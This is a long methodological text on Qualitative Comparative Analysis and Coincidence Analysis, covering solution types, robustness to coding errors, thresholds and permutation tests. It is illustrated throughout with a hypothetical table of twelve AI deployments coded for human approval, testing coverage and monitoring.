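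Only one case keeps the deployment example from having this problem. Six of the seven deployments that did not fail had human approval, a consistency of 0.86, which is just below the conventional 0.9 for a necessary condition. If the one exception had failed, approval would have been necessary for avoiding failure. The analysis would then imply both that a system without approval in a tested setting fails, because it lacks approval, and that it does not fail, because its tests covered the setting.

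*Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (Thiem 2015) raises another objection. Researchers usually test only single conditions for necessity, but an "or" statement can be necessary too. In the deployment example, every failed system had human approval or monitoring, so "not A or not M" has a consistency of 1.0. Under the rule, the analyst may not assume failures in rows where both A and M are present, which excludes 111 and 101. The necessity of N already excludes 100 and 101, so no assumptions are left and the analyst gets the conservative solution again.

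Thiem found the same effect in data on whether democracy survived in 18 European countries between the world wars. Eight conditions, most of them "or" statements, passed the 0.9 threshold for necessity, and together they excluded all 23 empty rows. He then reanalysed 36 outcomes from 21 published studies, lowering the threshold to 0.75, which tends to let more conditions through. In 29 of the 32 outcomes he could assess, the rule excluded every assumption that the parsimonious solution would have used.

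Defenders of the rule reply that researchers should accept a necessary condition only if it is informative and makes sense as a concept, as well as passing a threshold. The statement "not A or not M" is uninformative because it is true of all twelve deployments, including the seven that did not fail. Similarly, one of Thiem's eight conditions was that a country was industrialised or not urbanised, and all 18 countries fit that description on balance.

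This answers Thiem well, at least for conditions as empty as these, but it does not answer Cooper and Glaesser, whose two necessary conditions are single and easy to interpret. Inconvenience is also the more informative condition by the usual measure, with coverage of 5/7 (0.71) as a necessary condition for failure, compared with 5/8 (0.63) for advice as a necessary condition for success. An analyst who relies on advice and ignores inconvenience needs a reason from outside the table.

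Cooper and Glaesser suggest that researchers add only the missing rows whose outcomes they can defend, then analyse the table as if it were complete. For the deployments, an analyst who could defend adding only row 111, as a failure, would get the intermediate solution again. The assumption would then appear in the table, where readers could challenge it.

### Which solution shows causes?

Methodologists also disagree about which solution, if any, identifies causes. COMPASSS's *Special Issue of Quality & Quantity on QCA and Causation* (2021) introduces a journal issue with six pieces on the dispute.

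In *Parsimony and Causality*, the philosopher Michael Baumgartner (2015) argues that only the most parsimonious solutions can represent causes. He starts from the fact that a sufficient combination stays sufficient when an irrelevant condition is added. If high national income, strong left parties and a small foreign population always go with good education, then those three conditions plus a blond prime minister do too. The prime minister's hair color makes no difference, so it is not a cause. On Mackie's account, a cause has to be an indispensable part of its combination. A solution that contains dispensable parts may therefore list conditions that are not causes.

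Baumgartner tested the three solutions on an invented world whose causes he had fixed. A large native population and a high national income each caused good education on its own. A large native population also caused strong left parties, as did strong unions. Parties and unions therefore had no effect on education, but they often occurred alongside its causes. He gave QCA error-free data covering every combination that could occur in this world. Parties and unions still appeared in the conservative solution and in an intermediate solution that used one plausible assumption. The parsimonious solution contained only the two real causes.

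To reach it, however, the software had to assume good education in six empty rows, five of which described combinations that could not exist in the invented world. Some, for example, had a large native population but no strong left parties, although the first always caused the second. Baumgartner accepts that this is a serious flaw, since anything follows from an impossible assumption. He blames the way QCA drops conditions, which requires pairs of rows that differ in only one condition. Coincidence Analysis, which a later section explains, avoids such assumptions by dropping a condition whenever no observed case contradicts the shorter combination.

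This argument changes what the parsimonious solution for the deployments means. Baumgartner later explains in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* (2021) that researchers who look for causes in this way want each combination to contain only real causes, even if the combination does not guarantee the outcome. The "A" in "A or (N and M)" then means that acting without approval is part of some route to failure. The comparison between rows 110 and 010 supports that claim but does not show that A is enough without N, so the developer who cut the testing budget would have read too much into the result.

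Rubinson and Ragin, by contrast, regard QCA as descriptive and leave causal inference to the study of individual cases. Schneider and Rohlfing (2014) similarly recommend follow-up case studies to look for causal mechanisms and conditions the analysis left out. On this view, a dispensable condition in a solution does less harm because the case studies can expose it. The solution needs to be plausible enough to guide those studies.

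Researchers also disagree about whether they can drop a condition without relying on theory. *QCA and causal knowledge* (Damonte, 2021) describes two camps. One sees theoretical restrictions on empty rows as a source of bias towards what the researcher already believes. The other replies that calling a condition irrelevant is itself a counterfactual claim, that the outcome would still have occurred if the condition had been different, and that only theory can make this claim plausible when nobody has observed such a case. Both points apply to the deployments. As long as rows 100 and 101 are empty, an analyst who expects testing to help will keep N in the solution because of that expectation, and an analyst without that expectation has no evidence for removing N.

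### Robust sufficiency

In *Critical Tension*, Dușa (2022) argues that sufficiency and parsimony conflict and that the best solution balances them. A short combination is easier to use, but each condition the analyst removes makes it less certain that the remaining ones will produce the outcome. Dușa calls a combination robustly sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome, and defends the intermediate solution as the best way to find such combinations.

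Baumgartner objects that no combination of five or six conditions guarantees anything in the real world. For example, all the known causes of global economic growth were in place in January 2020, and then the pandemic reversed that growth. He therefore proposes a weaker definition of sufficiency. A combination is robustly sufficient if it always produces the outcome under ideal circumstances, when all the unmeasured background conditions it needs are present and no unmeasured cause can produce the outcome by another route. It is *minimally* robustly sufficient if no smaller part of it is robustly sufficient on its own.

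Suppose the real causes of failure are "(A and N) or (N and M)". Then "A and N and not M" is robustly sufficient, but not minimally so, because "A and N" would be enough. "A" alone is not robustly sufficient. A safety team could use the longer combination to recognise dangerous deployments, but would do better with the minimal one when deciding what to change.

### Tests on artificial data

Real cases cannot be used to test which solution finds these combinations most often, because nobody knows the true causes of those cases for certain. Some prominent QCA users have dismissed tests on artificial data as unsuitable for judging the method. Baumgartner and Thiem (2020) reply in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* that testing the method requires artificial data, although they also criticise earlier simulations.

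For the 2021 paper, Baumgartner generated 1,000 random causal structures with five possible conditions and one outcome. He produced all 32 possible cases for each structure, then deleted 2, 9 or 16 of them to imitate limited diversity. He added copies of the remaining cases to make samples of 26 to 130 cases. In the crisp-set tests, he also replaced 0, 5 or 15 per cent of the cases with ones that contradicted the true structure, to imitate measurement errors and unmeasured causes. Further tests used fuzzy sets. In total, he analysed 15,000 data sets, each at three consistency thresholds.

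The simplest output, the truth table before any minimisation, did best at finding robustly sufficient combinations. In the crisp-set tests, 89 per cent of the truth-table rows that passed the threshold were robustly sufficient, compared with 85 per cent of combinations in the conservative solution and 64 per cent of those in the parsimonious solution. Longer combinations are more likely to be robustly sufficient because each extra condition rules out more of the situations in which the outcome might not occur.

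The order reversed for minimal combinations. The following table gives the percentage of combinations in each crisp-set solution that were minimally robustly sufficient.

| Solution | Data without errors | Only 2 of 32 cases deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Unminimised rows | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative | 28 | 34 |
| Intermediate, default expectations | 58 | 47 |
| Intermediate, correct expectations | 60 | 48 |
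| Parsimonious | 75 | 52 |

The results without errors are averages over all levels of missing cases, and the results with two cases deleted are averages over all levels of error. Even when Baumgartner gave the software correct expectations about the direction of each condition, the intermediate solution still performed worse than the parsimonious one. But no solution performed well when the data contained errors. Only 21 per cent of the combinations in the parsimonious solution were then minimally robustly sufficient, and the figure fell to 7 per cent with half the cases deleted, 15 per cent errors and a threshold of 0.75.

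Dușa had reported tests in which the intermediate solution did best. Baumgartner answers that these tests used a single causal structure and data without errors, and that it is unclear what they measured. He acknowledges that his own tests also have limits. The errors were random, while real coding mistakes are often biased in one direction, and he set the thresholds mechanically instead of choosing them to suit each table. His score is the share of reported combinations that are correct, so it does not penalise a solution for missing a route to the outcome. A missed route would matter to anyone using the results to prevent failures.

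The tests also used more complete data than many small studies have. They always kept at least half of the possible combinations, whereas Stokke had a quarter of them and only ten cases. The results give little reason to trust the details of any solution based on data like Stokke's.

### Reading the solutions together

*Relevant, Irrelevant, or Ambiguous* (Haesebrouck, 2023) proposes interpreting all three solutions together because they have complementary strengths, with the parsimonious one identifying the causally relevant conditions. In the deployment example, the data support a role for A in one route to failure and for N and M in another. The conservative solution combines A with N and "not M" in the first route. The parsimonious solution drops N and "not M" from that route, and the data do not show whether they matter there. The intermediate solution keeps N and drops "not M" because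 of the analyst's beliefs about testing and monitoring.

The analyst could also look for a deployment to fill one of the empty rows. Suppose a thirteenth deployment has the code 100, meaning it acts without approval, under monitoring, in a setting that its tests covered. If it did not fail, the software could no longer reduce "A and N" to A, and the parsimonious solution would become "(A and N) or (N and M)", the same as the intermediate one. If it did fail, both solutions would be "A or (N and M)", and the consistency of N as a necessary condition would drop to 5/6, or 0.83, below the usual threshold. One deployment is weak evidence, but it would bear directly on whether testing protects systems that act without approval, which none of the original twelve can show.

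## How much do errors and analysts' choices change the answer?

The analysis of the twelve deployments used a consistency threshold of 0.75. If the analyst raises it to 0.8, row 110 no longer counts as leading to failure, because only three of its four deployments failed. That leaves only row 011, and the intermediate and parsimonious solutions both shrink to:

N and M

The answer no longer includes acting without approval, and it leaves three of the five failures unexplained. The conservative solution becomes "not A and N and M", so human approval now appears in the only route to failure.

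Changing a single code can have the opposite effect. Suppose a second coder rereads the file on the one 110 deployment that did not fail, counts an operator's routine sign-off as approval, and changes the code to 010. Row 110 now contains three deployments, all failures, and passes any threshold. But all seven deployments that did not fail are now coded as having human approval, which makes approval look necessary for avoiding failure. Enhanced Standard Analysis then encounters a contradiction that this one deployment's original code had prevented.

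The choice between 0.75 and 0.8 matters here because the row has four cases. With crisp sets, a row of one, two or three cases reaches 0.75 only if every case has the outcome, so both thresholds give the same result. A row of four with one exception passes at the lower threshold and fails at the higher one.

The twelve deployments have 48 codes, 12 for the outcome and 36 for the conditions. With the threshold at 0.75, 22 of these codes would each alter the conservative solution if changed alone. Five are the outcome codes for the five failures; changing the outcome of any other deployment makes no difference. The other 17 are condition codes, including all nine for the three failures in row 110.

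### Errors in the outcome

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis: How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference*, ran a similar test on data about 16 rich democracies. The outcome was a strong welfare state. The conditions were a strong left party, strong unions, a corporatist industrial system (in which organised labour and employers take part in making policy) and sociocultural homogeneity. The unaltered data gave two routes:

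(left party and unions and corporatism) or (unions and corporatism and homogeneity)

Hug then reversed the outcome of one country at a time. Twelve of the 16 reversals left the solution unchanged. The exceptions were Ireland, Belgium, Japan and New Zealand, each the only country with its combination of conditions. Reversing Ireland or Belgium removed one of the two routes, while reversing Japan or New Zealand added a third. For Japan, the new route was homogeneity without a strong left party, strong unions or corporatism.

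Such errors occur in practice. *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa, 2016) traces the history of these data. Ragin's original fuzzy scores for a generous welfare state were 0.52 for Japan and 0.56 for New Zealand, which put both countries just inside the set. Grofman and Schneider later moved both outside it. Hug's copy of the data also contained accidental changes to the outcomes of Germany and the Netherlands.

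Thiem and colleagues found that 64 of the 120 possible pairs of reversals (53 per cent) change the solution at a threshold of 0.75. At thresholds above 0.8, a single contrary case removes the row that holds five of the seven strong welfare states, and the solution changes for nine of the 16 single reversals and 99 of the 120 pairs (83 per cent). Hug's table for two errors matches the 83 per cent figure, although the text of his article gives a little over 60 per cent.

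Leaving countries out affected the solution less than miscoding them. Dropping one country changed the solution in two of 16 runs, and dropping two changed it in 29 of 120.

Hug notes that errors in the outcome variable of a regression make the estimates less certain, provided the errors are unrelated to the other variables. A basic QCA solution has no margin of error to show this uncertainty. An error either changes the formula or leaves it as it was, and a reader who sees only the final formula cannot tell which.

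A formula can change without becoming false. Thiem and colleagues point out that two solutions are compatible if one contains only claims that the other also contains. Without Ireland, the welfare-state data still give one of the two original routes. The extra route that appears when Japan's outcome changes is a new claim. By this standard, raising the threshold for the deployments does limited harm to the intermediate solution, because the analyst loses one of its two routes but keeps "N and M" and gains no false finding.

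### The chance that a solution survives

Thiem and colleagues also criticise the practice of introducing a fixed number of errors. An error in one case usually makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, so they give every case the same independent probability of error, *p*. The conservative solution survives if every row keeps its status as leading or not leading to the outcome, and the probability of this is the product of the probabilities for the separate rows. For errors in the outcomes of the twelve deployments, with a threshold of 0.75, these are:

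row 110: (1 − p)³ + 3p²(1 − p)²

row 011: (1 − p)²

rows 010, 001 and 000 together: (1 − p²)³

Row 110 keeps its status if all three of its failures are coded correctly, or if one of them and the deployment that did not fail are both miscoded. Row 011 keeps its status only if both of its failures are coded correctly. Each of the other rows changes status only if both of its deployments are miscoded.

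Multiplying the three expressions gives a 77 per cent chance that the solution survives when 5 per cent of outcomes are wrong, 59 per cent when 10 per cent are, and 33 per cent when 20 per cent are. These are plausible error rates. Hug cites a survey in which about 10 per cent of respondents gave wrong answers about whether they had changed jobs. He also estimated that as many as 20 per cent of outcomes were wrong in several data sets on civil war and social protest. The calculation leaves out errors in the conditions, although conditions make up three quarters of the codes.

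### Thresholds and calibration in published studies

*Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) replicated three fuzzy-set studies and varied the analysts' choices of consistency thresholds, minimum number of cases per truth-table row, and calibration anchors.

The first study was about welfare spending in South Korea. One of its models had three conditions: a large elderly population, unemployment and high GDP per capita. This model produced nine different solutions across all the settings that Krogslund and colleagues tried.

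The second was a study of rapid trade liberalisation under 61 Latin American governments. A threshold of 0.75 and a minimum of two cases per row reproduced its main result. When the threshold was raised to 0.77, the solution also required weak economic growth. With the threshold at 0.77 and a minimum of one case per row, three more combinations appeared.

Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, replies that these tests exaggerate the problem. Krogslund and colleagues drew 3,000 pairs of thresholds from the whole range between 0 and 1, although thresholds below 0.75 are irrelevant in practice. The upper threshold in each pair does not affect which rows count as leading to the outcome. Rohlfing finds that within the relevant range, all three studies are more stable than Krogslund and colleagues reported.

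This is a good reason to discount the figure of nine solutions. It is not a reason to discount the Latin American result, because a careful researcher might choose either 0.75 or 0.77 as the threshold. The third study was about why some of 15 European Union member states wanted a common foreign policy. When one case was enough for a row, the solution changed each time the threshold moved by about 0.06, even among the highest thresholds.

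Such small changes to the threshold matter with fuzzy sets. The consistency of a crisp row with four cases can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so most small changes have no effect. Fuzzy consistency can take any value from 0 to 1, so a row may well fall between 0.75 and 0.77.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. When Krogslund and colleagues shifted the crossover point at random by up to 2.5 per cent, the number of solutions for South Korea more than doubled. In the Latin American study, shifts of up to 5 per cent made little difference as long as the consistency threshold was above 0.5.

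### Conditions that have nothing to do with the outcome

Krogslund and colleagues then added a condition made of random numbers to each study. A sound method should usually discard it, but it became part of a solution in 75.2 per cent of runs for South Korea, 99 per cent for Latin America, and all 10,000 for the European Union.

The deployment table shows how this happens. Suppose the analyst tosses a coin for each deployment and enters the results as a fourth condition. The coin divides the four deployments in row 110 between two new rows, heads and tails:

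- With a probability of 1/8, all four land on the same side. That row has a consistency of 0.75 and passes. The row for the other side is empty, so the conservative solution has no basis for removing the coin.
- With a probability of 7/8, the coin separates at least one failure from the deployment that did not fail. The row that contains only failures has a consistency of 1.0. The other row has two failures out of three at best, so it does not pass. The coin now seems to explain why one deployment escaped.

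The conservative solution therefore always contains the coin toss, and the parsimonious solution contains it at least seven times in eight. Adding a condition for actions that are hard to reverse, as the analyst considered earlier, would work in the same way, so the resulting improvement in consistency would not be evidence that reversibility matters.

*Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (Lucas and Szatrowski, 2014) had already raised this problem for crisp sets. According to Krogslund and colleagues, its tests suggested that adding unrelated variables routinely yields false positives. But the article is a poor basis for judging the method. Rohlfing refers to a "notorious mistake" in its first simulation. He also argues that no test on a single artificial data set can show how a method performs in general, since that data set may or may not suit the method.

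Krogslund and colleagues avoided the second problem by repeating their test many times. But they again drew the thresholds at random, so their percentages include settings that no researcher would use. The coin toss in the deployment table doesn't depend on such settings, because it uses a threshold of 0.75.

In *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*, Ragin and Olsen (2014) object that artificial data have no real cases behind them, whereas a QCA researcher knows the cases and would never include a coin toss.

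Rohlfing agrees that knowledge of the cases improves a study, but thinks this defence would make QCA unnecessary. Showing from case studies that a condition is irrelevant takes the same comparisons that the software makes when it minimises the truth table, so a researcher who could identify every irrelevant condition this way would not need the software. QCA is worth running only when knowledge of the cases is incomplete, and the researcher may then include irrelevant conditions.

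Knowing the cases is a better defence against miscoding. A researcher can check whether anyone was monitoring a system without knowing why it failed.

### Errors and sample size together

A later simulation study argues that QCA users face a "double bind" because small samples leave out many combinations, while larger ones make errors harder to avoid. Of the 199 QCA articles from 2016 to 2019 that the study examined, a quarter had fewer than 25 cases and half had fewer than 63.

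The study used an invented law that connected four conditions to an outcome. It generated hundreds of thousands of data sets with 20 to 300 cases from this law, and added as many as three cases that contradicted it. It then compared the parsimonious solutions with the law.

One objection to earlier simulations in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* was that a partial answer can still be correct. If the real causes of failure are "(A and N) or (N and M)", an analyst who finds only "N and M" has missed one combination of causes but claimed nothing false. The new study therefore measured the share of a solution's causal claims that were false separately from the share of all true causal claims that the solution included. The table below gives the results for false claims.

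| Cases | Cases that contradict the law | Consistency threshold | False causal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 1 | 0.75 | About 30% |
| About 20 | 3 | 0.75 | About 60% |
| About 50 | 1 | 0.75 | About 20% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | About 38% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0 | Over 70% |

The study's introduction also gives figures of 30 and 60 per cent for samples of 50, which seem inconsistent with the 20 per cent in its detailed results.

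More data did not help at a threshold of 1.0, which was the default in several QCA programs, because one contrary case disqualifies a row however many other cases support it. A threshold of 0.75 gave much better results in large samples but helped little in small ones, where a contrary case may be one of only two or three in its row.

Solutions also tended to be incomplete. QCA was unlikely to recover the whole law with fewer than about 70 cases. When some combinations were more common than others, as they are in most real data, it typically needed more than 300.

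*Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* advises researchers looking for causes, particularly in medicine and public health, to use only the parsimonious solution. But all the false claims in the table came from parsimonious solutions, so choosing them does not protect an analyst against bad data.

### When several solutions fit equally well

Sometimes the software finds more than one solution of the same type, and there is no basis in the data for choosing among them. Methodologists call this *model ambiguity*. It can arise even if every incident is coded correctly.

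Suppose the analyst adds a thirteenth deployment with the code 101, which acts without approval and without monitoring in a setting that its tests covered, and which did not fail. The parsimonious solution can no longer reduce the first route to A alone. There are now two ways to write it:

(A and N) or (N and M)

(A and not M) or (N and M)

Both formulas match the same six deployments, five of which failed, so they have the same consistency and coverage. They differ only on the code 100, a monitored system that acts without approval in a tested setting, for which only the second formula predicts failure. Recoding one of the 001 deployments as 101 would create the same ambiguity.

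The choice is easy in this example because few people would expect monitoring to contribute to a failure. An analyst who rules that out gets the first formula as the intermediate solution. The choice would be much harder if M stood for something like "the developer is a large company", which could plausibly make failures either more or less likely.

In the simulations on the double bind, the software returned one solution for 77 per cent of the data sets, two for 13 per cent and three for 2 per cent. It returned more than three for the rest, including 72 for one data set. The study scored only the best solution for each data set, which favours QCA because a researcher with several candidates does not know which is best.

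Baumgartner and Thiem have argued that ambiguity is also widespread in published research. Readers may not notice it because, as Thiem and colleagues warn, some QCA programs do not find every solution that fits the data. A study that reports one formula may therefore have missed others that fit just as well. When a study reports several formulas, its results support only the claim that one of them is right, so a developer should not treat every route in every formula as a finding.

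### Ten to thirty cases from incomplete reports

A study of 20 AI deployments with three conditions and an outcome needs 80 codes. If coders get each code right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all 80 are right is 0.98⁸⁰, about 20 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance is below 2 per cent, and the analyst should expect about four errors. In the simulations, three cases that contradicted the true pattern were enough to make most of the causal claims false in a sample of this size, though not every wrong code creates such a case.

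Incomplete reports may do more damage than these simulations suggest, because the simulated errors were random. *Dealing with Errors in QCA* (Maggetti and Levi-Faur, 2013) treats systematic errors as a separate problem. Investigators of a serious failure look for missing safeguards and often find some. Nobody may have looked as closely at a system that caused no trouble, so a coder might accept the operator's statement that someone was monitoring it.

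Suppose this happened with the two deployments coded 010, and nobody was monitoring either of them. Their correct code would be 011. That row would then contain four deployments but only two failures, a consistency of 0.5, and the route "N and M" would disappear. A larger sample collected in the same way would not solve this problem, because the new cases would contain the same error.

Missing information causes a similar difficulty. A report that does not mention monitoring is weak evidence that there was none, but in a crisp set the analyst must code it as 0 or 1. Excluding the deployment can also change the answer, as Hug's tests with missing countries showed. If a route depends on such a guess, the analyst should say so beside the formula.

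With 10 to 30 such cases, the rows of the truth table are often more informative than the formula. For example, the contrast between rows 110 and 010 is the same whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.8, although it too depends on how the cases are coded. The formula adds a judgement about which differences matter, and with so few cases that judgement can depend on a single deployment.

The analyst can at least identify these deployments and check them first. For the conservative solution at 0.75, the 22 sensitive codes include the outcomes of all five failures and whether anyone was really monitoring the two deployments coded 010. Formal robustness checks test several changes at once, but an analyst can test single codes in an afternoon, before asking an operator for more records.

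## Which checks and newer methods make results more reliable?

Testing codes one at a time shows an analyst which files to check first. But the analyst also chose the thresholds and calibration rules, and a solution that survives a change to any one of these settings might not survive changes to several at once. In *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA*, Oana and Schneider (2021) propose three tests that cover all these settings.

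### The robustness protocol

The first test is to find the *sensitivity range* of each setting, the values over which the formula stays the same. In the deployment example, the intermediate solution is "(A and N) or (N and M)" at any consistency threshold from just above 0 to 0.75, so the threshold of 0.75 is at the upper end of its range. The minimum number of cases per row can be one or two without changing the formula, but at three only row 110 has enough cases. With fuzzy sets, the analyst also finds the range for each calibration anchor.

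The second test measures changes in fit. The analyst lists the solutions that other reasonable settings could have produced and takes their overlap as the *test set*. The *robust core* is the part of the original solution that is also in the test set. If the only plausible alternative for the deployments is a threshold of 0.8, which gives "N and M", then the robust core is also "N and M". Its consistency is 1.0, compared with 0.83 for the original solution, but its coverage is 0.4 instead of 1.0.

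The third test sorts the cases into three groups. *Robust* cases belong to both the original solution and the test set, *shaky* cases belong only to the original solution, and *possible* cases belong only to the alternatives. The two deployments coded 011 are robust, the four coded 110 are shaky, and none falls in the *possible* group. A safety team could therefore rely more on what it learned from the two 011 failures, and would need more evidence before acting on the 110 route.

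The results depend on which alternatives the analyst considers plausible. In the software's documentation, *rob.singletest function* gives an example with a consistency threshold of 0.87 and at least two cases per row. It compares this solution with one at a threshold of 0.7 and another that needs only one case per row. The comparison is demanding because 0.7 is below the conventional minimum. An analyst who tried only 0.86 and 0.88 would probably find the solution robust. Choosing the alternatives before seeing their results makes it harder to pick only those that favor the original solution, whether deliberately or by accident.

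### Leaving cases out

The R package qcaERT adds tests that rerun the analysis on fewer cases. It appeared in May 2026, and Marisguia describes it in *Enhanced Robustness Tests for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*.

A leave-one-out test repeats the analysis with each case dropped in turn. For the deployments, the solution changes in three of the twelve runs, each of which drops one of the three failures in row 110. That leaves the row with two failures in three cases, which is too few to reach 0.75.

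A subsampling test drops several cases at once. There are 220 ways to choose nine of the twelve deployments, and the conservative solution stays the same in 104 of them (47 per cent). An analyst who had found only nine of these deployments would therefore have been about as likely as not to report a different solution. The 47 per cent is not the probability that the solution is true.

Another function in qcaERT varies the calibration anchors, the consistency threshold and the minimum number of cases at the same time. By default, it draws 100 random combinations of settings and records how often the solution changes. The package can also compare different sets of conditions, or check whether a pattern holds within groups of related cases. The group check would be useful if one company ran five of the twelve deployments, since those five might share a cause unrelated to A, N or M.

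If several solutions fit equally well, these functions use only the first unless the user chooses another, so an analyst should check for model ambiguity separately.

### Could chance produce the same result?

A solution can pass all of these tests and still be a coincidence. In *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Gibson and Vann (2018) examined how often QCA finds a solution in random data, where any solution is false. They ran QCA 2.5 million times on data sets of 10 to 60 cases with one to six conditions. The table gives the average effect of each choice on the odds of a false result (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one).

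| Change | Effect on the odds of a false result |
|---|---|
| Requiring one more case per row | 51% lower |
| Raising the consistency threshold from 0 to 1 | 58% lower |
| Using the conservative instead of the parsimonious solution | 56% lower |
| Adding one case to the sample | 3% higher |
| Going from an outcome that never occurs to one that always does | About 10 times higher |

The minimum number of cases per row had the largest effect, and each increase roughly halved the odds of a false result. The effect of the consistency threshold depended on how common the outcome was. When 10 per cent of cases had the outcome, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the chance of a false result from about 50 to 20 per cent. When 90 per cent had it, raising the threshold did not help.

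Because the effects vary so much, Gibson and Vann recommend testing each study separately. Their software generates 2,000 random data sets that match the real one in the number of cases and conditions and in how often each condition and the outcome occur. It then runs QCA on all of them with the researcher's settings and counts how many produce a solution.

Gibson and Vann tried this on 67 counties in Florida, 19 of which had held a rally of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. With five conditions, a threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case per row, QCA found three combinations, each with a consistency of 1.0. But 94 per cent of the random data sets also gave a solution. With a threshold of 0.9 and at least three cases per row, one combination remained, which accounted for six of the 19 counties, and only 6 per cent of the random data sets gave a solution. They describe this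 result as significant at the 1 per cent level, although by their own estimate it narrowly misses even the usual 5 per cent level.

Their test checks whether random data would give *any* solution, not whether they would give one as good as the real one. If failure in the twelve deployments had nothing to do with the three conditions, each of the 792 possible sets of five failures would be equally likely. In 536 of these sets (68 per cent), at least one row reaches a consistency of 0.75, so QCA would return a solution. But the solution accounts for all five failures, as the real one does, in only 16 sets (2 per cent).

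The 2 per cent figure holds only if the analyst chose A, N and M before looking at the outcomes. Someone who tried ten unrelated sets of conditions would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one that fit this well.

*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) proposed a related permutation test for individual combinations. The test keeps the conditions fixed and shuffles the outcome among the cases many times to see how often a combination does as well by chance. It also corrects for the number of combinations that QCA examines, since one of many is likely to do well by chance. A later version of the software, *fsQCApermTest*, shuffles the outcome 10,000 times by default.

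By this standard, neither route to failure is convincing by itself. Row 110 would have at least three failures in 15 per cent of the 792 arrangements, and row 011 would have two failures, also in 15 per cent, before any correction for testing all five rows that have cases. The twelve deployments therefore give some evidence that the three conditions together are related to failure, but much weaker evidence for either combination.

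### How many conditions can the cases support?

Axel Marx and Adrian Duşa also used random data to set benchmarks for how many conditions a given number of cases can support. They were concerned that with enough conditions, almost every case has a row to itself, so contradictory rows disappear and even meaningless data look perfectly consistent.

The table below shows the chance that random data contain no contradictory truth-table rows. The figures come from a simplified calculation and are not Marx and Duşa's benchmarks. The calculation assumes that each case is equally likely to fall into any truth-table row and has a 50 per cent chance of the outcome.

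| Conditions | 10 cases | 20 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.4% | Below 0.1% |
| 5 | 49% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 7 | 84% | 48% | 18% |

To keep this chance at or below about 5 per cent, an analyst needs slightly more than ten cases for three conditions. Twenty cases can support four conditions, or perhaps five, and thirty can support six. These are upper limits, because the calculation covers only one set of conditions. An analyst who starts with ten candidate conditions and keeps the four that remove all contradictions has in effect tested 210 sets. Recovering the true causes takes many more cases than keeping this chance low.

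### Coincidence Analysis

Coincidence Analysis (CNA) looks for the same kind of causes as QCA but without a truth table. Baumgartner and Ambühl set out the current procedure in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*. It starts with single conditions and moves to longer combinations only when necessary.

The analyst sets a minimum consistency and a minimum coverage, here 0.75 for both. The software first tests each condition and its absence, and keeps any that are consistent enough. It then tests pairs, but skips any pair that contains something it has already kept, since the extra part would be redundant. After that it tests triples, and so on. These are the most important results for the deployments:

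| Tested | Deployments | Failures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| N | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| M | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| N and M | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

A passes alone and "N and M" passes as a pair, while everything else either falls short or contains one of these. The software then checks whether the combinations account for enough of the failures. A covers 0.6 of them and "N and M" covers 0.4, so neither is enough alone. Joined by "or", they cover all five, which gives:

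A or (N and M)

This is the same formula as QCA's parsimonious solution, but CNA reached it without assuming any outcomes for the three empty rows. It left N out of the first route because the four observed deployments with A were already consistent enough. Baumgartner and Ambühl stress that leaving a condition out of a model means only that the data contain no evidence that it matters there, not that it is irrelevant.

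The two methods differ more at a threshold of 0.8. QCA gives only "N and M". CNA finds the same combination but rejects it because its coverage of 0.4 is too low, so it returns no model. Baumgartner and Ambühl defend this caution by arguing that low coverage is a sign of unmeasured causes, which could also be responsible for the patterns the analysis found.

Because CNA starts from single conditions, it can also leave out redundant conditions that QCA keeps. Baumgartner and Ambühl give an example in which "A and B and C" has a consistency of 3/4 (0.75), "A and B" has 8/11 (0.73), and A alone has 15/20 (0.75). With a threshold of 0.75, a method that removes one condition at a time stops at the first step, because dropping C lowers the consistency below the threshold. CNA tests A first and does not add B or C, because A alone meets the threshold.

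### Causal chains

QCA treats one factor as the outcome and the rest as its possible causes. CNA can treat every factor as a possible outcome, so it can find causal chains. Baumgartner and Ambühl illustrate this with Brian Downing's theory of early modern Europe. In this theory, commercial wealth was one of several ways for a country to avoid a military revolution, and countries that avoided one and had a tradition of medieval constitutionalism developed liberal democracy. Wealth contributed to democracy only by helping countries avoid a military revolution.

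In a causal chain, a budget cut might leave an AI system unmonitored, which then leads to a failure if the setting is untested. A QCA that included both the budget cut and the missing monitoring would not show that one caused the other. Analysts using CNA can specify a causal order, for example by ruling out that a failure in June caused a staffing decision in March. But establishing a chain takes more evidence than explaining a single outcome, because each link needs support, and twelve cases rarely provide enough.

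### CNA and QCA on artificial data

Baumgartner and Ambühl compared the two methods in 48 kinds of test, using QCA's parsimonious solution. The tests covered every combination of four problems (an irrelevant condition, a missing cause, missing configurations, and cases that did not fit the true structure) for crisp sets, fuzzy sets and conditions with more than two values. For each kind of test, they generated 30 to 50 random causal structures and produced data from them.

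CNA and QCA both avoided errors in every test where the data had neither missing causes nor contrary cases. CNA made fewer false claims than QCA in many of the harder tests and performed equally well in the others. It recovered the complete structure about as often as QCA or more often. The gap was largest when an irrelevant condition, a missing cause and contrary cases occurred together.

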